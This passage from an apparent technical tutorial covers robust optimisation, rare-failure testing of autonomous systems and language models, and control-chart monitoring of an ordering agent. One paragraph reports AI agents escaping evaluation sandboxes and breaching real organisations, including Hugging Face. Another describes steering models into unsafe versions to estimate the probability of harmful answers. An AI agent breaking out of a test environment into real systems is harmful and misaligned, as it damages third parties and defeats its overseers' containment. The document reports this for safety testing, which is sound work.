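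The other example does include the full game. It divides money among six exchange-traded funds, with data up to 2024 for training and 2025 for testing. Of four values of $\gamma$ between 0.01 and 10, 0.1 gave the best result in the test period, so allowing the largest shifts did not produce the best portfolio. However, the test covers only one year, and a planner would have to choose $\gamma$ before seeing that year's data.

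The example's stress test is weaker still. It lowers the daily return of every fund by 0.1 percentage points. Since each portfolio is fully invested in the six funds, every portfolio's return falls by the same amount, so the test can't show which portfolio holds up better under stress. A useful test would lower some funds' returns more than others, as real crises do.

Other researchers have tested generated scenarios on power systems, though not this worst-case procedure:

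- Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Decision-Focused Scenario Generation and Selection for Efficient and Robust Grid Dispatch*, trained generators to reduce the operating cost of the resulting dispatch plans. In case studies with DRO, costs were 0.80% to 2.02% lower than with generators trained only to match past data.
- *Operationally Feasible Synthetic Power-Grid Scenarios via Learning the AC-Operable Joint Distribution* (2026) generates grid scenarios, calculates the cheapest workable dispatch for each, and then raises demand step by step to see how well the grid copes.

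These are more relevant tests than images of digits, but lower average costs are weak evidence about rare blackouts. Many planners won't need a generative model. The tutorial recommends simpler methods for problems with few variables or little data, and the warehouse example with three demand levels can be solved in a spreadsheet.

### A two-stage inventory model

Dai and colleagues show how the parts could work together in the example of a plant that supplies a distribution centre. A scenario contains the daily demand $D_t$, the shipping times and the plant's capacity $K_t$ for the whole period. A generator trained on past data supplies the nominal distribution of scenarios. Each day, the policy uses the data observed so far to choose how much to produce, $x_t$, and how much to ship, $y_t$.

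The plant's stock $I^P_t$ follows

$$I^P_{t+1} = I^P_t + x_t - y_t.$$

On any day, the plant cannot make more than its capacity $K_t$ or ship more than its stock plus that day's production.

The centre has stock $I^D_t$ or a backlog $B_t$, but never both. If $a_t$ is what arrives that day, then

$$I^D_{t+1} - B_{t+1} = I^D_t - B_t + a_t - D_t, \qquad I^D_{t+1}B_{t+1} = 0.$$

For example, a plant that starts the day with 50 units, makes 20 and ships 40 has 30 left. A centre that starts with 10 units, receives 30 and faces demand for 60 ends the day with no stock and a backlog of 20.

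The policy $\pi$ minimises the worst-case expected cost of production, storage and backlog:

$$\min_{\pi}\; \sup_{P \in \mathcal{P}(P_0)}\; \mathbb{E}_P\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \big(c\,x_t + h_P I^P_{t+1} + h_D I^D_{t+1} + p\,B_{t+1}\big)\Big].$$

Here $c$, $h_P$, $h_D$ and $p$ are costs per unit. The designer can add a service target, such as a limit on the worst-case probability of a backlog each day or on the worst-case CVaR of the backlog's size.

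Dai and colleagues report no experiments with this formulation, and anyone who wants to use it must first resolve several issues. The adversary needs its own constraints, because a shift of 18 units would turn a capacity of 10 into −8. Shipping times are whole days in this model, so a transport map cannot move 2 days to 2.4. The distribution that makes costs highest may differ from the one that causes the most backlogs, so the planner has to look for each separately. If the ambiguity set allows demand to stay above the plant's capacity for long enough, no policy can meet the service target.

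### From invariants to runtime triggers

Dai and colleagues also propose a six-step protocol for robust design. With invented figures for the simpler warehouse, it might look like this:

1. *Define the invariants and the loss.* Stock never exceeds 80 units, and the loss is the daily cost of leftovers and shortages.
2. *Identify plausible kinds of shift.* A local festival or a competitor's closure could bring more days with a demand of 100.
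3. *Choose the type of ambiguity set.* Moving probability between known demand levels covers this shift. New demand levels would need a Wasserstein set.
4. *Set its size from past periods of stress.* In the worst quarter on record, the share of days with a demand of 100 rose from 10% to 18%. The designer rounds the increase of 8 points up to 10.
5. *Tune the trade-off between caution and performance.* The designer compares expected and worst-case costs and chooses an order of 60.
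6. *Tie runtime triggers to the worst-case bound.* The alarm goes off when the average daily cost over 30 days exceeds 32 dollars.

With an order of 60, the alarm in step 6 goes off when demand reaches 100 on more than six of the 30 days. Even if nothing has changed, this happens by chance in about 3% of 30-day periods. A single alarm is therefore a reason to check the demand data, not proof that the ambiguity set was too small.

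Dai and colleagues want managers and regulators to see the nominal and worst-case results side by side. Otherwise a designer could make any system look safe by choosing a small set of plausible conditions, or justify any expense by choosing a large one.

### How power grids plan for failures

Grid planners have long planned for listed contingencies. Under the *N-1* rule, a grid with $N$ components must keep working after losing any one of them. In an *N-1-1* study, planners remove one component, allow the operators to make prescribed corrections, and then remove another.

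Suppose three generators with capacities of 70, 60 and 50 MW have to supply 100 MW. A reserve generator can add another 50 MW but takes half an hour to start.

| Event | Capacity left | Enough for 100 MW? |
|---|---|---|
| The 70 MW generator fails | 110 MW | Yes |
| The reserve then starts | 160 MW | Yes |
| The 60 MW generator fails afterwards | 100 MW | Just enough |
| The 70 and 60 MW generators fail together | 50 MW | No |

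The grid passes N-1 and N-1-1, since no other order of failures leaves less than 100 MW. But it cannot survive the two largest generators failing at the same moment, so the half hour between failures matters as much as the amount of reserve. A real study also checks voltages and power lines, because the remaining lines can overload even when there is enough generation.

Dai and colleagues see these rules as DRO-style reasoning that institutions already practise. The planner chooses the reserves, and the adversary chooses the worst event on the list. No one has to estimate how likely each failure is, and everyone can see which failures the plan covers. But the number of cases to check grows quickly when the list includes combinations of failures. A grid with 1,000 components has 1,000 single failures but 999,000 ordered pairs.

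The list also leaves out some combinations of failures, such as a storm that brings down five lines in an hour or a software fault that disables every generator of the same model. Dai and colleagues suggest adding ambiguity sets for weather and renewable generation, so that planners also prepare for failures with a common cause. Engineers can keep the N-1 and N-1-1 rules as hard limits and use DRO to decide how much reserve to buy beyond what those rules require.

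### Choosing the size of the set

The best decision is sometimes the same across a wide range of sizes. In the warehouse example, the best order is 40 if the adversary may move less than 3.3 percentage points, and 60 for any size from there up to 20 points. A designer unsure whether to allow 8 or 15 points would order 60 either way. It makes sense to try several sizes before spending much effort on estimating the right one.

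In other problems, a badly shaped ambiguity set can make a plan too cautious. In *Calibrating Ambiguity Set via Diagnostic Transport for Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Zhou, Cucuzzella and Zhu (2026) point out that such a set must be very large to contain the true distribution. It then also contains many implausible distributions, and guarding against them makes the plan perform worse. Zhou and colleagues therefore use new data to correct the forecast before choosing the set's size.

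Suppose the forecast gives demand a 10% chance of exceeding 70 units, but demand exceeds 70 on 25% of days. The forecast's estimate of the level that demand exceeds on 25% of days is then too low, so the method raises it to 70. It corrects the other percentiles in the same way and applies the correction to every distribution in the ambiguity set. In synthetic tests and a power-outage application, the method led to better decisions than standard Wasserstein DRO.

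Their guarantee assumes that the new data come from the same conditions as the future. Calibration can therefore correct a forecast that is persistently wrong, but not one that becomes wrong only later. Using past periods of stress, as in step 4 of the protocol, has a similar limit because they include only crises that have already happened.

### When conditions fall outside the set

A worst-case bound holds only for the distributions in the set. Suppose demand is 100 on half of all days, 70 on 20% and 40 on 30%. The order of 60 then costs an average of 50 dollars a day, above the bound of 32. An order of 40 would cost even more, an average of 72 dollars a day.

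A cautious order can also be wasteful. If demand falls to 40 every day, ordering 60 wastes 20 dollars a day, while ordering 40 would cost nothing. These conditions are also outside the set, but the cost stays below the bound of 32, so an alarm tied to that bound would never go off. The planner also needs an alarm that monitors the demand pattern.

A demand of 160 would cost 200 dollars in one day. The adversary in the warehouse example could only move probability between demands of 40, 70 and 100, so it could never choose 160. A Wasserstein budget of 2 would allow such a demand on up to 3.3% of days. Neither set, however large, would include a day on which the supplier delivers nothing, because the model treats only demand as uncertain. To cover such days, the designer has to treat deliveries as uncertain too and solve the problem again.

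## Finding rare failures and estimating their probability

Before engineers let a system act by itself, they can run it in a simulator and try to make it fail. They may want to learn how it fails so they can fix it, or how often it fails so they can decide whether to use it. In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman and Gillman (2026) call the first task exploration and the second estimation.

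Finding failures and estimating their probability require different tests. A search for failures can make conditions as hostile as the simulator allows, and it has gone well if nine runs out of ten end in a crash. But that crash rate doesn't measure how often the system would fail in normal operation. Estimating that probability also requires knowing how common each test condition is in normal operation. A least-favourable distribution doesn't provide this information, because an adversary chooses it to do damage.

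### Why plain testing is too slow

Plain *Monte Carlo simulation* draws random conditions as often as they occur in reality and counts the failures. If a system fails with probability $p$ per trial, it gets through $n$ independent trials without a failure with probability $(1-p)^n$. At 95% confidence, the upper bound on $p$ after a clean record is the value that makes this 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \;\Rightarrow\; p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

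Several earlier figures come from this *3/n rule*, including the 10% bound for 30 clean Beer Game runs and the three million clean orders needed for a bound of one in a million. If one trial fails, the bound rises to about $4.7/n$, and testers need about 4.7 million trials to reach the same one-in-a-million bound.

Estimating the probability takes longer still. The relative standard error of the estimate is

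$$\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{np}} \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{np}},$$

where $np$ is the expected number of failures. An error of 10% therefore requires about 100 failures, which means 100 million trials if the probability is one in a million. Dangerous aircraft encounters can be rarer than that. At a probability of $10^{-9}$, Katz and colleagues point out, engineers would have to simulate billions of encounters.

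### Adaptive stress testing

Engineers often stress test aircraft collision-avoidance systems by varying climb rates, accelerations and miss distances, but they can't list every difficult encounter by hand. *Adaptive stress testing* (AST) instead uses a learning algorithm to search for the most likely path to failure. Collision avoidance was one of its first uses. According to Katz and colleagues, researchers have since applied AST to flight management systems, driving software and language models.

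AST treats the test as a series of decisions by an opponent. Suppose a car cuts in ahead of a truck whose sensors misjudge the car's position:

- The *state* is the position and speed of both vehicles.
- The *disturbance* $a_t$ is the error that the opponent adds to the car's measured position at step $t$.
- The *likelihood term* $\log p(a_t)$ is lower for less likely errors.
- The *failure reward* at the end favours runs that end in a collision.

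Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, combine these into the total reward

$$\sum_t \log p(a_t) \;-\; \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if the truck collides,} \\ \alpha + c\,d_{\min} & \text{if it does not.}\end{cases}$$

Here $d_{\min}$ is the smallest distance to the nearest vehicle during the run, and the testers choose $\alpha$ and $c$. The opponent receives a smaller penalty for a near miss than for an uneventful run, so its training can progress toward collisions before it has caused any.

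Adding log-probabilities is the same as multiplying probabilities, so the collision with the highest reward is the most likely one. Suppose the errors have a standard deviation of 1 metre, and the truck collides if the errors over three steps add up to 3 metres. A single error of 3 metres lowers the log-likelihood by $3^2/2 = 4.5$, while three errors of 1 metre lower it by 1.5. The path with three small errors is therefore $e^3$ (about 20) times as likely, but an engineer who tests only large errors would miss it.

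The opponent usually learns by reinforcement learning, trying disturbances and repeating those that earn more reward. This is harder when suppliers deliver parts of the simulator as closed software and the opponent cannot see the full state. In *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems*, Sitorus, Tràn and colleagues (2026) had this problem with a ship's collision-avoidance system, so they gave the opponent a memory of earlier observations.

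### Diffusion-based failure sampling

AST can settle on one kind of failure and repeat it. *Diffusion-based failure sampling* (DiFS) tries to learn the whole range of likely failures. It trains a diffusion model, the kind of scenario generator described earlier, in rounds:

1. Draw sequences of disturbances, at first from the assumed noise distribution and later from the model.
2. Run each sequence in the simulator and record the smallest distance to another vehicle.
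3. Keep the most dangerous sequences, for example the worst 30%.
4. Retrain the model on them and repeat.

The first rounds don't need to contain any collisions, because the model only has to learn what makes some runs more dangerous than others.

### The commercial truck study

Researchers had mostly tested AST and DiFS on simple driving models. In July 2026, Warner and colleagues at Stanford and the autonomous-truck company Torc Robotics reported results for a commercial truck's driving software. In the simulation, a car cuts in front of the truck on a highway while errors distort the truck's perception of the car's position. The errors grow with distance, and their standard deviation along the road is 2 metres for a car 50 metres ahead.

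| Method | Training runs | Test runs | Test runs with a collision | Average log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain simulation | None | 2,000 | 0 | – |
| AST | 1,000 | 300 | 94.6% | −2,870 |
| DiFS | 1,000 | 300 | 3.1% | −1,491 |

In plain simulation, a standard research model of a driver crashed in 40.1% of runs, while the commercial software had no collisions in 2,000 runs. By the 3/n rule, the software's collision probability in this scenario is below about 0.15%. The 2,000 runs took 26 hours, and at that speed the 100 million runs needed to estimate a one-in-a-million risk would take about 150 years.

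AST's 94.6% figure does not measure how dangerous the truck is, because by then the opponent had learned which errors cause a collision. The gap of about 1,380 in log-likelihood means a typical AST sequence was $10^{599}$ times less likely than a typical DiFS sequence. Some of the gap may come from differences in run length, since the log-likelihood is summed over every step up to the collision.

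The tuning runs suggest why AST, which is meant to find the *most likely* failure, found less likely ones. Raising $\alpha$ from 1,000 to 10,000 increased the share of runs that ended in a collision from 72% to 96%, but lowered the average log-likelihood from −2,124 to −5,360. A large penalty for failing to cause a collision outweighs the penalty for absurd errors.

DiFS found only nine collisions, along with ten near misses. Warner and colleagues classify four of the nine as unavoidable, because the truck would have had to brake harder than it physically can. But the required braking passed that limit only 0.23 seconds before impact on average, so earlier braking might have prevented some of these four too.

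#### What the noise analysis found

Warner and colleagues then analysed 300 failures found by AST, using *principal component analysis*, which describes many sequences as mixtures of a few basic patterns. Sideways errors followed one consistent pattern. Errors along the road fell into three groups and had more influence on whether the truck collided. Errors just before the collision mattered most.

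The researchers turned each group into one representative error sequence and replayed it. The truck collided in every scenario they tried, so its developers have a few short test cases to work on. The sequences are rough summaries, though, since the first three patterns explained 40% of the variation in the errors along the road. AST also first shifted the car's apparent position to the right, which served no useful purpose because a collision requires the car to appear too far to the left.

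Nobody has yet checked whether these failures would occur on a real road. The noise model is also based on an upper limit from a specification, not on measurements of real sensors, and it treats the errors at each step as independent. Real errors can persist, as Katz and colleagues note for the bearing measurements of aircraft. Ten successive errors of two standard deviations have a relative likelihood of $e^{-20}$, or about two in a billion, if they are independent, but $e^{-2}$, or about 14%, if one misaligned sensor causes all ten. The model could therefore make a fairly common failure look practically impossible.

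### Importance sampling

Neither search gives a failure probability. *Importance sampling* does, by simulating dangerous conditions more often than they occur and correcting for it afterwards. Let $p(x)$ be the real probability density of the conditions $x$, and $q(x)$ the density that the tester samples from. Let $I(x)$ be 1 if the system fails and 0 if it does not. Then

$$\Pr(\text{failure}) = \int I(x)\,p(x)\,dx = \int I(x)\,\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,q(x)\,dx = \mathbb{E}_q\big[I(x)\,w(x)\big], \qquad w(x) = \frac{p(x)}{q(x)}.$$

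The tester adds up the weights $w$ of the failed runs and divides by the total number of runs. If a condition is 1,000 times as common in the test as in reality, each failure under it counts as a thousandth of a failure. The only requirement is that $q$ gives some probability to every failure that can happen in reality.

Suppose a sensor error follows a standard normal distribution and the system fails when the error exceeds 4.75. The true probability is 1.02 in a million. A tester could sample from a normal distribution centred on 4.75 instead, so that about half the runs fail. The weight is

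$$w(x) = \frac{e^{-x^2/2}}{e^{-(x-4.75)^2/2}} = e^{\,11.28 - 4.75x}.$$

A failure at 4.75 has a weight of about 13 in a million, one at 5 about 4 in a million, and one at 6 about 0.03 in a million. With these weights, around 540 runs give a standard error of 10%, while plain simulation needs 98 million runs for the same precision.

### The cross-entropy method

The best place to sample is obvious in this example, but not for a system with hundreds of uncertain inputs. An ideal sampling distribution would contain only failures, in their real proportions. Every weight would then equal the failure probability, and a single run would give the exact answer. Nobody can construct this distribution without already knowing that answer, so the *cross-entropy method* approaches it in steps:

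1. Draw samples from the current distribution.
2. Find the level that 10% of the samples exceed, or use the real failure threshold if that is lower.
3. Fit a new distribution to the samples above this level, using importance weights to keep their real proportions.
4. Repeat until the level reaches the real threshold, then estimate the probability with fresh samples.

If the tester can shift only the normal distribution's mean, the mean moves from 0 to about 1.76, then 3.32, 4.80 and finally 4.95. The cross-entropy method is named after the quantity that the fit minimises, which measures how poorly the new distribution matches the ideal one. Katz and colleagues describe the method as a systematic way to choose which aircraft encounters to simulate.

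### Subset simulation

*Subset simulation* divides a rare failure into a chain of more common events. A one-in-a-million failure $F$ can be the last of six events $F_1, \dots, F_6$, each with a probability of 0.1 given the one before:

$$\Pr(F) = \Pr(F_1)\,\Pr(F_2 \mid F_1)\cdots\Pr(F_6 \mid F_5) = 0.1^6 = 10^{-6}.$$

For the sensor error, these events are errors above 1.28, 2.33, 3.09, 3.72, 4.26 and 4.75. A tester draws 1,000 errors and keeps the highest 100. The tester then makes small random changes to those 100 to bring the number back up to 1,000, using a rule that preserves the errors' real proportions and rejects anything below the current level. The tester keeps the highest 100 again and repeats the process.

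The six levels together take about 5,500 runs. The relative standard error would be 23% if the samples were independent, but it is larger because many samples descend from the same few earlier samples.

The method needs a score that rises as the system approaches failure, such as one based on the shrinking distance to another vehicle. If a program crashes on one particular input value, with no warning signs at nearby values, the tester has no intermediate levels to use.

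### A confident wrong answer

Suppose the system in the example also fails when the sensor error is below −4.5. This happens 3.4 times in a million, so the total failure probability is 4.4 in a million. A tester who samples around 4.75 would see an error below −4.5 about once in $10^{20}$ runs.

After 540 runs, the tester would report a failure probability of about 1.0 in a million, less than a quarter of the true value, with a standard error of 10%. With 54,000 runs, the standard error falls to 1%, but the estimate is still wrong. The method is unbiased in theory only because a failure on the other side, which is extremely unlikely to turn up, would have a weight of about $10^{14}$.

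A common check is the *effective sample size*, $(\sum w)^2 / \sum w^2$, calculated over the failed runs. It drops when a few large weights dominate the estimate. Here it is about 85 whether or not the second failure region exists, because failures missing from the sample have no weights. It is safer to search with several methods first, then sample around every failure region found. Drawing 10% of the runs from the real distribution also caps every weight at 10, although it won't reveal a region this rare.

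### Rare outputs of language models

Because a language model's answers are partly random, any given question has some probability of getting a harmful answer. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five fairly small open models on 313 harmful questions. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose its most likely next word, it gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the questions. When it answered each question 10,000 times with random sampling, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

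To avoid taking so many samples, Angell and colleagues draw answers from an unsafe version of the same model, which they create by shifting its internal activations. The weight of an answer is its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe one. This ratio is a product over all the tokens, so it can become extreme. The researchers limit it by mixing the two models at each token and switching to the original after a set number of tokens. If they mix the models equally for the first ten tokens, no weight can exceed $2^{10} = 1{,}024$. They choose these settings with the cross-entropy method.

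With 10 to 20 times fewer samples, the method produced results that generally agreed with the 10,000-sample estimates. But 10,000 samples are too few to confirm the smallest estimates, one of which is $5 \times 10^{-12}$. The method also requires access to the model's weights and relies on another model to recognise harmful answers.

Rewording a question slightly can greatly change the estimated probability of failure. For one question about spreading xenophobia, a paraphrase raised the estimate for the model Phi-4 from about one in a million to 19%. A precise estimate for one wording is therefore a poor guide to the probability for another.

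In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) estimated probabilities as low as $10^{-9}$. They changed the model's parameters until the rare event became common, while keeping the importance weights stable. They tested this method on more than 300 events whose probabilities they could establish independently. When the event was the appearance of certain tokens and its probability was below $10^{-7}$, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, even with training included.

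The estimates are still rough. On GPT-2, with 128 samples per estimate, 95% of estimates for events this rare were within a factor of about 16 of the truth. If the estimate is one in 100 million, the true probability could be anywhere from about one in six million to one in 1.6 billion. The larger of the two models in the study has only 2.6 billion parameters, because checking the accuracy takes so many samples.

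Other researchers use methods related to subset simulation. Text doesn't change in small steps, so *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) changes the model's internal activations instead. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) copies answers that look risky while the model is still writing them. Suppose 100 unfinished answers each have a weight of 0.01, and two of them look risky. The method continues 50 copies drawn from the two risky answers, each with a weight of $0.02/50 = 0.0004$, and 50 drawn from the other 98. If five of the risky copies turn out harmful and nothing else does, the estimated probability of a harmful answer is 0.002.

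Liu and colleagues prove that this estimate is unbiased no matter how the answers are grouped. A poor grouping only makes it less precise. Testers can also reuse the same answers if they later change the definition of harm, but such reuse may not work with a sampling model trained for the old definition.

### From small tests to deployment

Users ask far more questions than a developer can test. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, therefore measure the probability of a bad output for each test question and extrapolate the highest values. Let $Q(n)$ be the probability that one question in $n$ exceeds. They assume that

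$$-\log Q(n) = C\,n^{-k},$$

and they fit $C$ and $k$ to the ten highest probabilities in the test. Suppose one question in 100 exceeds $10^{-6}$ and one in 1,000 exceeds $10^{-4}$. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. At the same rate it reaches 2.7 for one question in 10,000 and 1.8 for one in 100,000, which is a probability of about 1.7%. The worst question at deployment would then be over 100 times as risky as the worst in the test.

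Jones and colleagues tested this on Claude 3 and 3.5 models, using 100 to 1,000 questions to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 questions. About 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of 10, but the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% were off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. About a third of the forecasts were too low, which is the more dangerous mistake. A simpler method based on a log-normal distribution was too low 72% of the time and had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude.

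Most of these tests measured the probability of one exact sentence. In a smaller test with Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers counted any answer that contained a key term, and the average error was only 0.17 orders of magnitude. This test is more realistic and its result is more encouraging, but it covers only one model and 10,000 questions.

In all these experiments, the test questions and the "deployment" questions came from the same source. Real attackers adapt, so forecasts for a real deployment would probably be less accurate. Angell and colleagues also report accurate forecasts for unseen questions, but they split 7,725 paraphrases of 309 questions at random, so paraphrases of the same question could end up in both groups, which would make forecasting easier.

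### Choices in designing a test

#### Scenarios

Estimating the probability of failure requires scenarios that match what the system will meet in use. The encounter models for the ACAS X aircraft systems were built from nine months of radar data covering much of the continental United States, and they include how the variables depend on each other. For example, aircraft at higher altitudes tend to fly faster, so drawing altitude and speed independently would give unrealistic encounters.

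Crash reports can be enough to search for failures. Parashar and Fan (2026), in *Scenario Generation for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems Using Real-World Failure Records*, began with 2,295 US crash records. They kept 235 that their simulator could reproduce, sorted them into 20 groups and had a language model write a scenario for each group. About 91% of the 235 crashes happened at intersections, but crash records leave out trips without a crash, so this figure doesn't show whether intersections are the riskiest places per mile.

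#### The definition of failure

Aircraft engineers usually count *near mid-air collisions*, in which two aircraft come within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally of each other. Fewer than one in ten of these would be an actual collision, so this definition gives testers at least ten times as many failures to count. It also lets the simulator treat each aircraft as a point.

Testers also can't assume that failures occur only in the hardest conditions. Li and colleagues tested eight open autopilots and found that, for most of them, passing a harder test did not imply passing easier ones. Subset simulation can therefore miss a failure in an ordinary situation, because the tester moves towards ever smaller distances.

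#### The simulator

A search for failures in simulation may find flaws in the simulator instead of the system. *Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems* (Parashar, Luo and colleagues, 2026) uses a simulator to suggest scenarios and a few tests on the target system, which take more resources, to correct the simulator's predictions. In tasks that included driving and a walking robot, this method found up to twice as many failures in the target system as other methods did with the same number of target tests. Aircraft engineers developing ACAS Xa flew 279 scripted encounters, partly to check their simulators against reality.

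Tests of software agents need an environment sealed off from real networks and accounts, because an agent that gets out can do real damage. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cyber evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, as the evaluation organisation METR described in an August report. Anthropic's models had also breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026).

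#### Diversity and stopping

A hundred collisions with the same cause give developers little more to fix than one, so Parashar and colleagues favour scenarios that differ from those already tested, as well as scenarios that are likely to cause failures. Testers can group failures by cause and stop searching when a fixed number of further runs produces no new group. This stopping rule is practical, but it gives no bound on the failures that remain.

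To estimate a failure rate, testers should fix the number of trials in advance. Suppose a system fails on average once in 1,000 trials. It has a 5% chance of passing 3,000 trials without a failure, which would wrongly suggest that its failure rate is below 0.1%. If the testers start a new set of 3,000 trials after each set with a failure and report only the one without, ten attempts raise that chance to 40%.

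Research offers little help in deciding when to stop testing. In *From Research to Practice* (Song, Nouri and colleagues, 2026), practitioners at a car company chose the two most important questions in testing driving systems that use one network from sensors to controls: which test methods suit such systems, and how to argue that testing is complete. The researchers found 16 relevant papers on the first question and one on the second.

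#### Retesting after a fix

After a fix, testers should rerun the old failures and then search again, since the change may have created new ones. Reusing a trained opponent can save time. Sitorus and colleagues report that theirs could be adapted to another version of the ship's collision-avoidance system. Repeated testing is still slow, and tuning ACAS X took 15 months of alternating between evaluation and changes.

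Runs without failures from before the fix don't count towards the 3/n rule for the new version. Reusing the old sampling distribution can be even more misleading. If engineers fix the failures above 4.75 in the sensor example but don't know about those below −4.5, another 540 runs centred on 4.75 will almost certainly show no failures. The tester would then estimate a failure probability of zero for a system that still fails 3.4 times in a million.

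## Monitoring, fallback and handover to people

A system that passed its tests can still go wrong later, because suppliers slow down, customers change their habits, or an update changes the model behind the agent. Dai and colleagues arrange the signals, agreed actions and named people from the first section in a loop. When a *signal* crosses its *trigger*, the software takes the agreed *action*, and a named person has the *authority* over what happens next. For the warehouse agent, with invented thresholds, the loop might look like this:

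| Signal | Trigger | Action | Who can lift it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety margin: free storage space at closing time | Below 10 units | No order above 20 units | The software, once the margin exceeds 20 units |
| Repairs: share of orders that the checking program changes | Alarm on a control chart | The reorder rule replaces the agent | Supply manager |
| Order variance: variance of daily orders divided by variance of daily demand | Above 2 for two months in a row | A buyer approves each order | Supply manager |
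| Records: gap between recorded and counted stock | More than 10 units | All ordering stops | Operations director |

The repair signal matters because the orders that reach suppliers may look normal while the agent gets worse. In *Ironies of Automation*, a paper about industrial control rooms, Bainbridge (1983) warned that automatic control can hide a failure by compensating for it until the problem is out of control. A program that repairs bad orders can do the same, so the monitor has to track what the agent proposed as well as what the warehouse bought.

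### Control charts

Free storage space has an obvious limit, but repairs and order sizes vary from day to day even when nothing is wrong. A *control chart* separates ordinary variation from a real change. The simplest kind, the Shewhart chart, raises an alarm when a measurement is more than three standard deviations from its normal average. It catches large jumps quickly but takes longer to detect small, lasting changes.

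The *cumulative sum* (CUSUM) chart adds up small deviations. Let $x_t$ be the measurement at time $t$, and $\mu_0$ and $\sigma_0$ its normal average and standard deviation. Then

$$y_t = \frac{x_t - \mu_0}{\sigma_0}, \qquad C_t^+ = \max(0,\; C_{t-1}^+ + y_t - k), \qquad C_t^- = \max(0,\; C_{t-1}^- - y_t - k).$$

$C^+$ tracks increases and $C^-$ tracks decreases. Both start at zero, and the chart raises an alarm when either exceeds a threshold $h$. The *reference value* $k$ makes the sums drift back to zero in normal operation. Designers usually set it to half the shift they want to detect, so $k = 0.5$ suits a shift of one standard deviation.

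Suppose the agent ordered 60 units a day on average in testing, with a standard deviation of 10, and then orders these amounts:

| Day | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order | 66 | 74 | 58 | 71 | 77 | 69 | 75 | 76 | 72 |
| $C^+$ | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 2.1 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 4.6 | 5.3 |

No order comes near the Shewhart limit of 90. The CUSUM chart raises an alarm on day 8 with a threshold of 4, and on day 9 with a threshold of 5. $C^+$ has been above zero since day 1, which suggests rechecking the orders from that day onward.

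### False alarms and delay

A lower threshold detects a change sooner but causes more false alarms. The usual measure is the *average run length*, the average number of observations before an alarm. SAS, a maker of statistical software, publishes these figures for CUSUM charts that watch for both increases and decreases, and the textbook chapter *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* gives the Shewhart figures:

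| Shift in standard deviations | Shewhart | CUSUM, $k=0.5$, $h=4$ | CUSUM, $k=0.5$, $h=5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (false alarms) | 370 | 168 | 465 |
| 0.5 | 155 | 26.6 | 38.0 |
| 1 | 43.9 | 8.4 | 10.4 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 2.2 | 2.6 |

The figures for $h = 4$ match those in a 1982 paper by Lucas and Crosier, which RDocumentation's *xcusum.arl* reproduces.

With one observation a day, a threshold of 4 gives a false alarm about every five and a half months, and a threshold of 5 about every 15 months. The higher threshold takes two days longer to detect a shift of one standard deviation. Suppose a false alarm costs 1,000 dollars, undetected drift costs 500 dollars a day, and one real shift happens each year. The higher threshold is then slightly better, because it avoids about 1.4 false alarms a year, saving 1,400 dollars, while the extra delay costs 1,000. If drift costs 2,000 dollars a day, the delay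 costs 4,000 and the lower threshold is clearly better.

False alarms become more frequent as the amount of data grows. With one observation a minute instead of one a day, a threshold of 5 gives about three false alarms a day. A company that runs 100 charts with this threshold on daily data can expect a false alarm every four or five days.

A chart can also detect changes too small to matter. If an agent places 10,000 orders a day and the checking program repairs 1% of them, the daily count is about 100 with a standard deviation of about 10. The chart would detect a rise from 1% to 1.1% in only eight to ten days. The documentation for the statistics program SigmaXL cites advice to choose a larger $k$ for this reason. With $k = 0.9$ and $h = 4.65$, the chart mostly ignores shifts of up to one standard deviation but still quickly detects shifts of 1.5 or more.

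### When the observations are not independent

All these run lengths are for observations that are independent and normally distributed, with a known average and standard deviation in normal operation. Operational data are often not independent. If a late truck causes a backlog, the agent may order more for several days, and the CUSUM chart counts the same disturbance each day. False alarms are then more frequent than the table shows.

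The order-variance signal would be especially bad if the software recalculated it daily from the previous 30 days of data, because consecutive values would share 29 of those days. Using separate months avoids the overlap but makes detection much slower.

Larsen, Stockmarr and colleagues (2019), in *Model Based Level Shift Detection in Autocorrelated Data Streams*, describe two common ways to adapt a control chart to autocorrelated data. The designer can keep the original chart and recalculate its limits to allow for the dependence, or can forecast each observation from earlier ones and chart the forecast errors. With the second method, a shift in the average that isn't detected on the first day may take a long time to detect. Suppose 80% of each day's deviation carries over to the next day. When the average shifts, the first forecast is off by the full shift, but later forecasts have partly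 adapted and are off by only a fifth of it.

Larsen and colleagues instead test a moving window of forecast errors for the pattern such a shift produces. In simulations, their method detected shifts about as well as a CUSUM chart of forecast errors when both had good settings, and it was more likely to identify when the shift began. This helps an investigator decide which past orders to review.

### Graded responses

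An alarm can have many causes, most of them minor, so stopping everything each time would be wasteful. There are four broad responses:

1. *Narrow the permitted actions.* The agent keeps working but may place only small orders with known suppliers.
2. *Switch to a fallback policy.* The simple reorder rule from the first section takes over.
3. *Require human approval.* The agent or the reorder rule proposes orders, and a buyer must accept them.
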